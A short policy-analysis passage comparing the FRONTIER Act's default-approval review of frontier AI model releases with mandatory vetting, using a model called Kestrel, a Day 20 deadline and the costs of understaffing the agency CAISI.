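Sexton's sharpest criticism of the FRONTIER Act is that it never requires anyone to decide, before a model is released, whether to block it. An overworked Secretary who hasn't read the Kestrel referral by Day 20 has in effect approved the launch. Under mandatory vetting, the same delay would keep Kestrel off the market.

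The second default is safer for a model with Kestrel's abilities, and much safer if the developer plans to publish the weights. But it would make any staff shortage expensive for developers with safe models. The extra $85 million a year that Sexton wants for CAISI is about what 17 weeks of delay would cost Kestrel's developer alone, so a government that makes vetting mandatory would save very little by understaffing the vetting.
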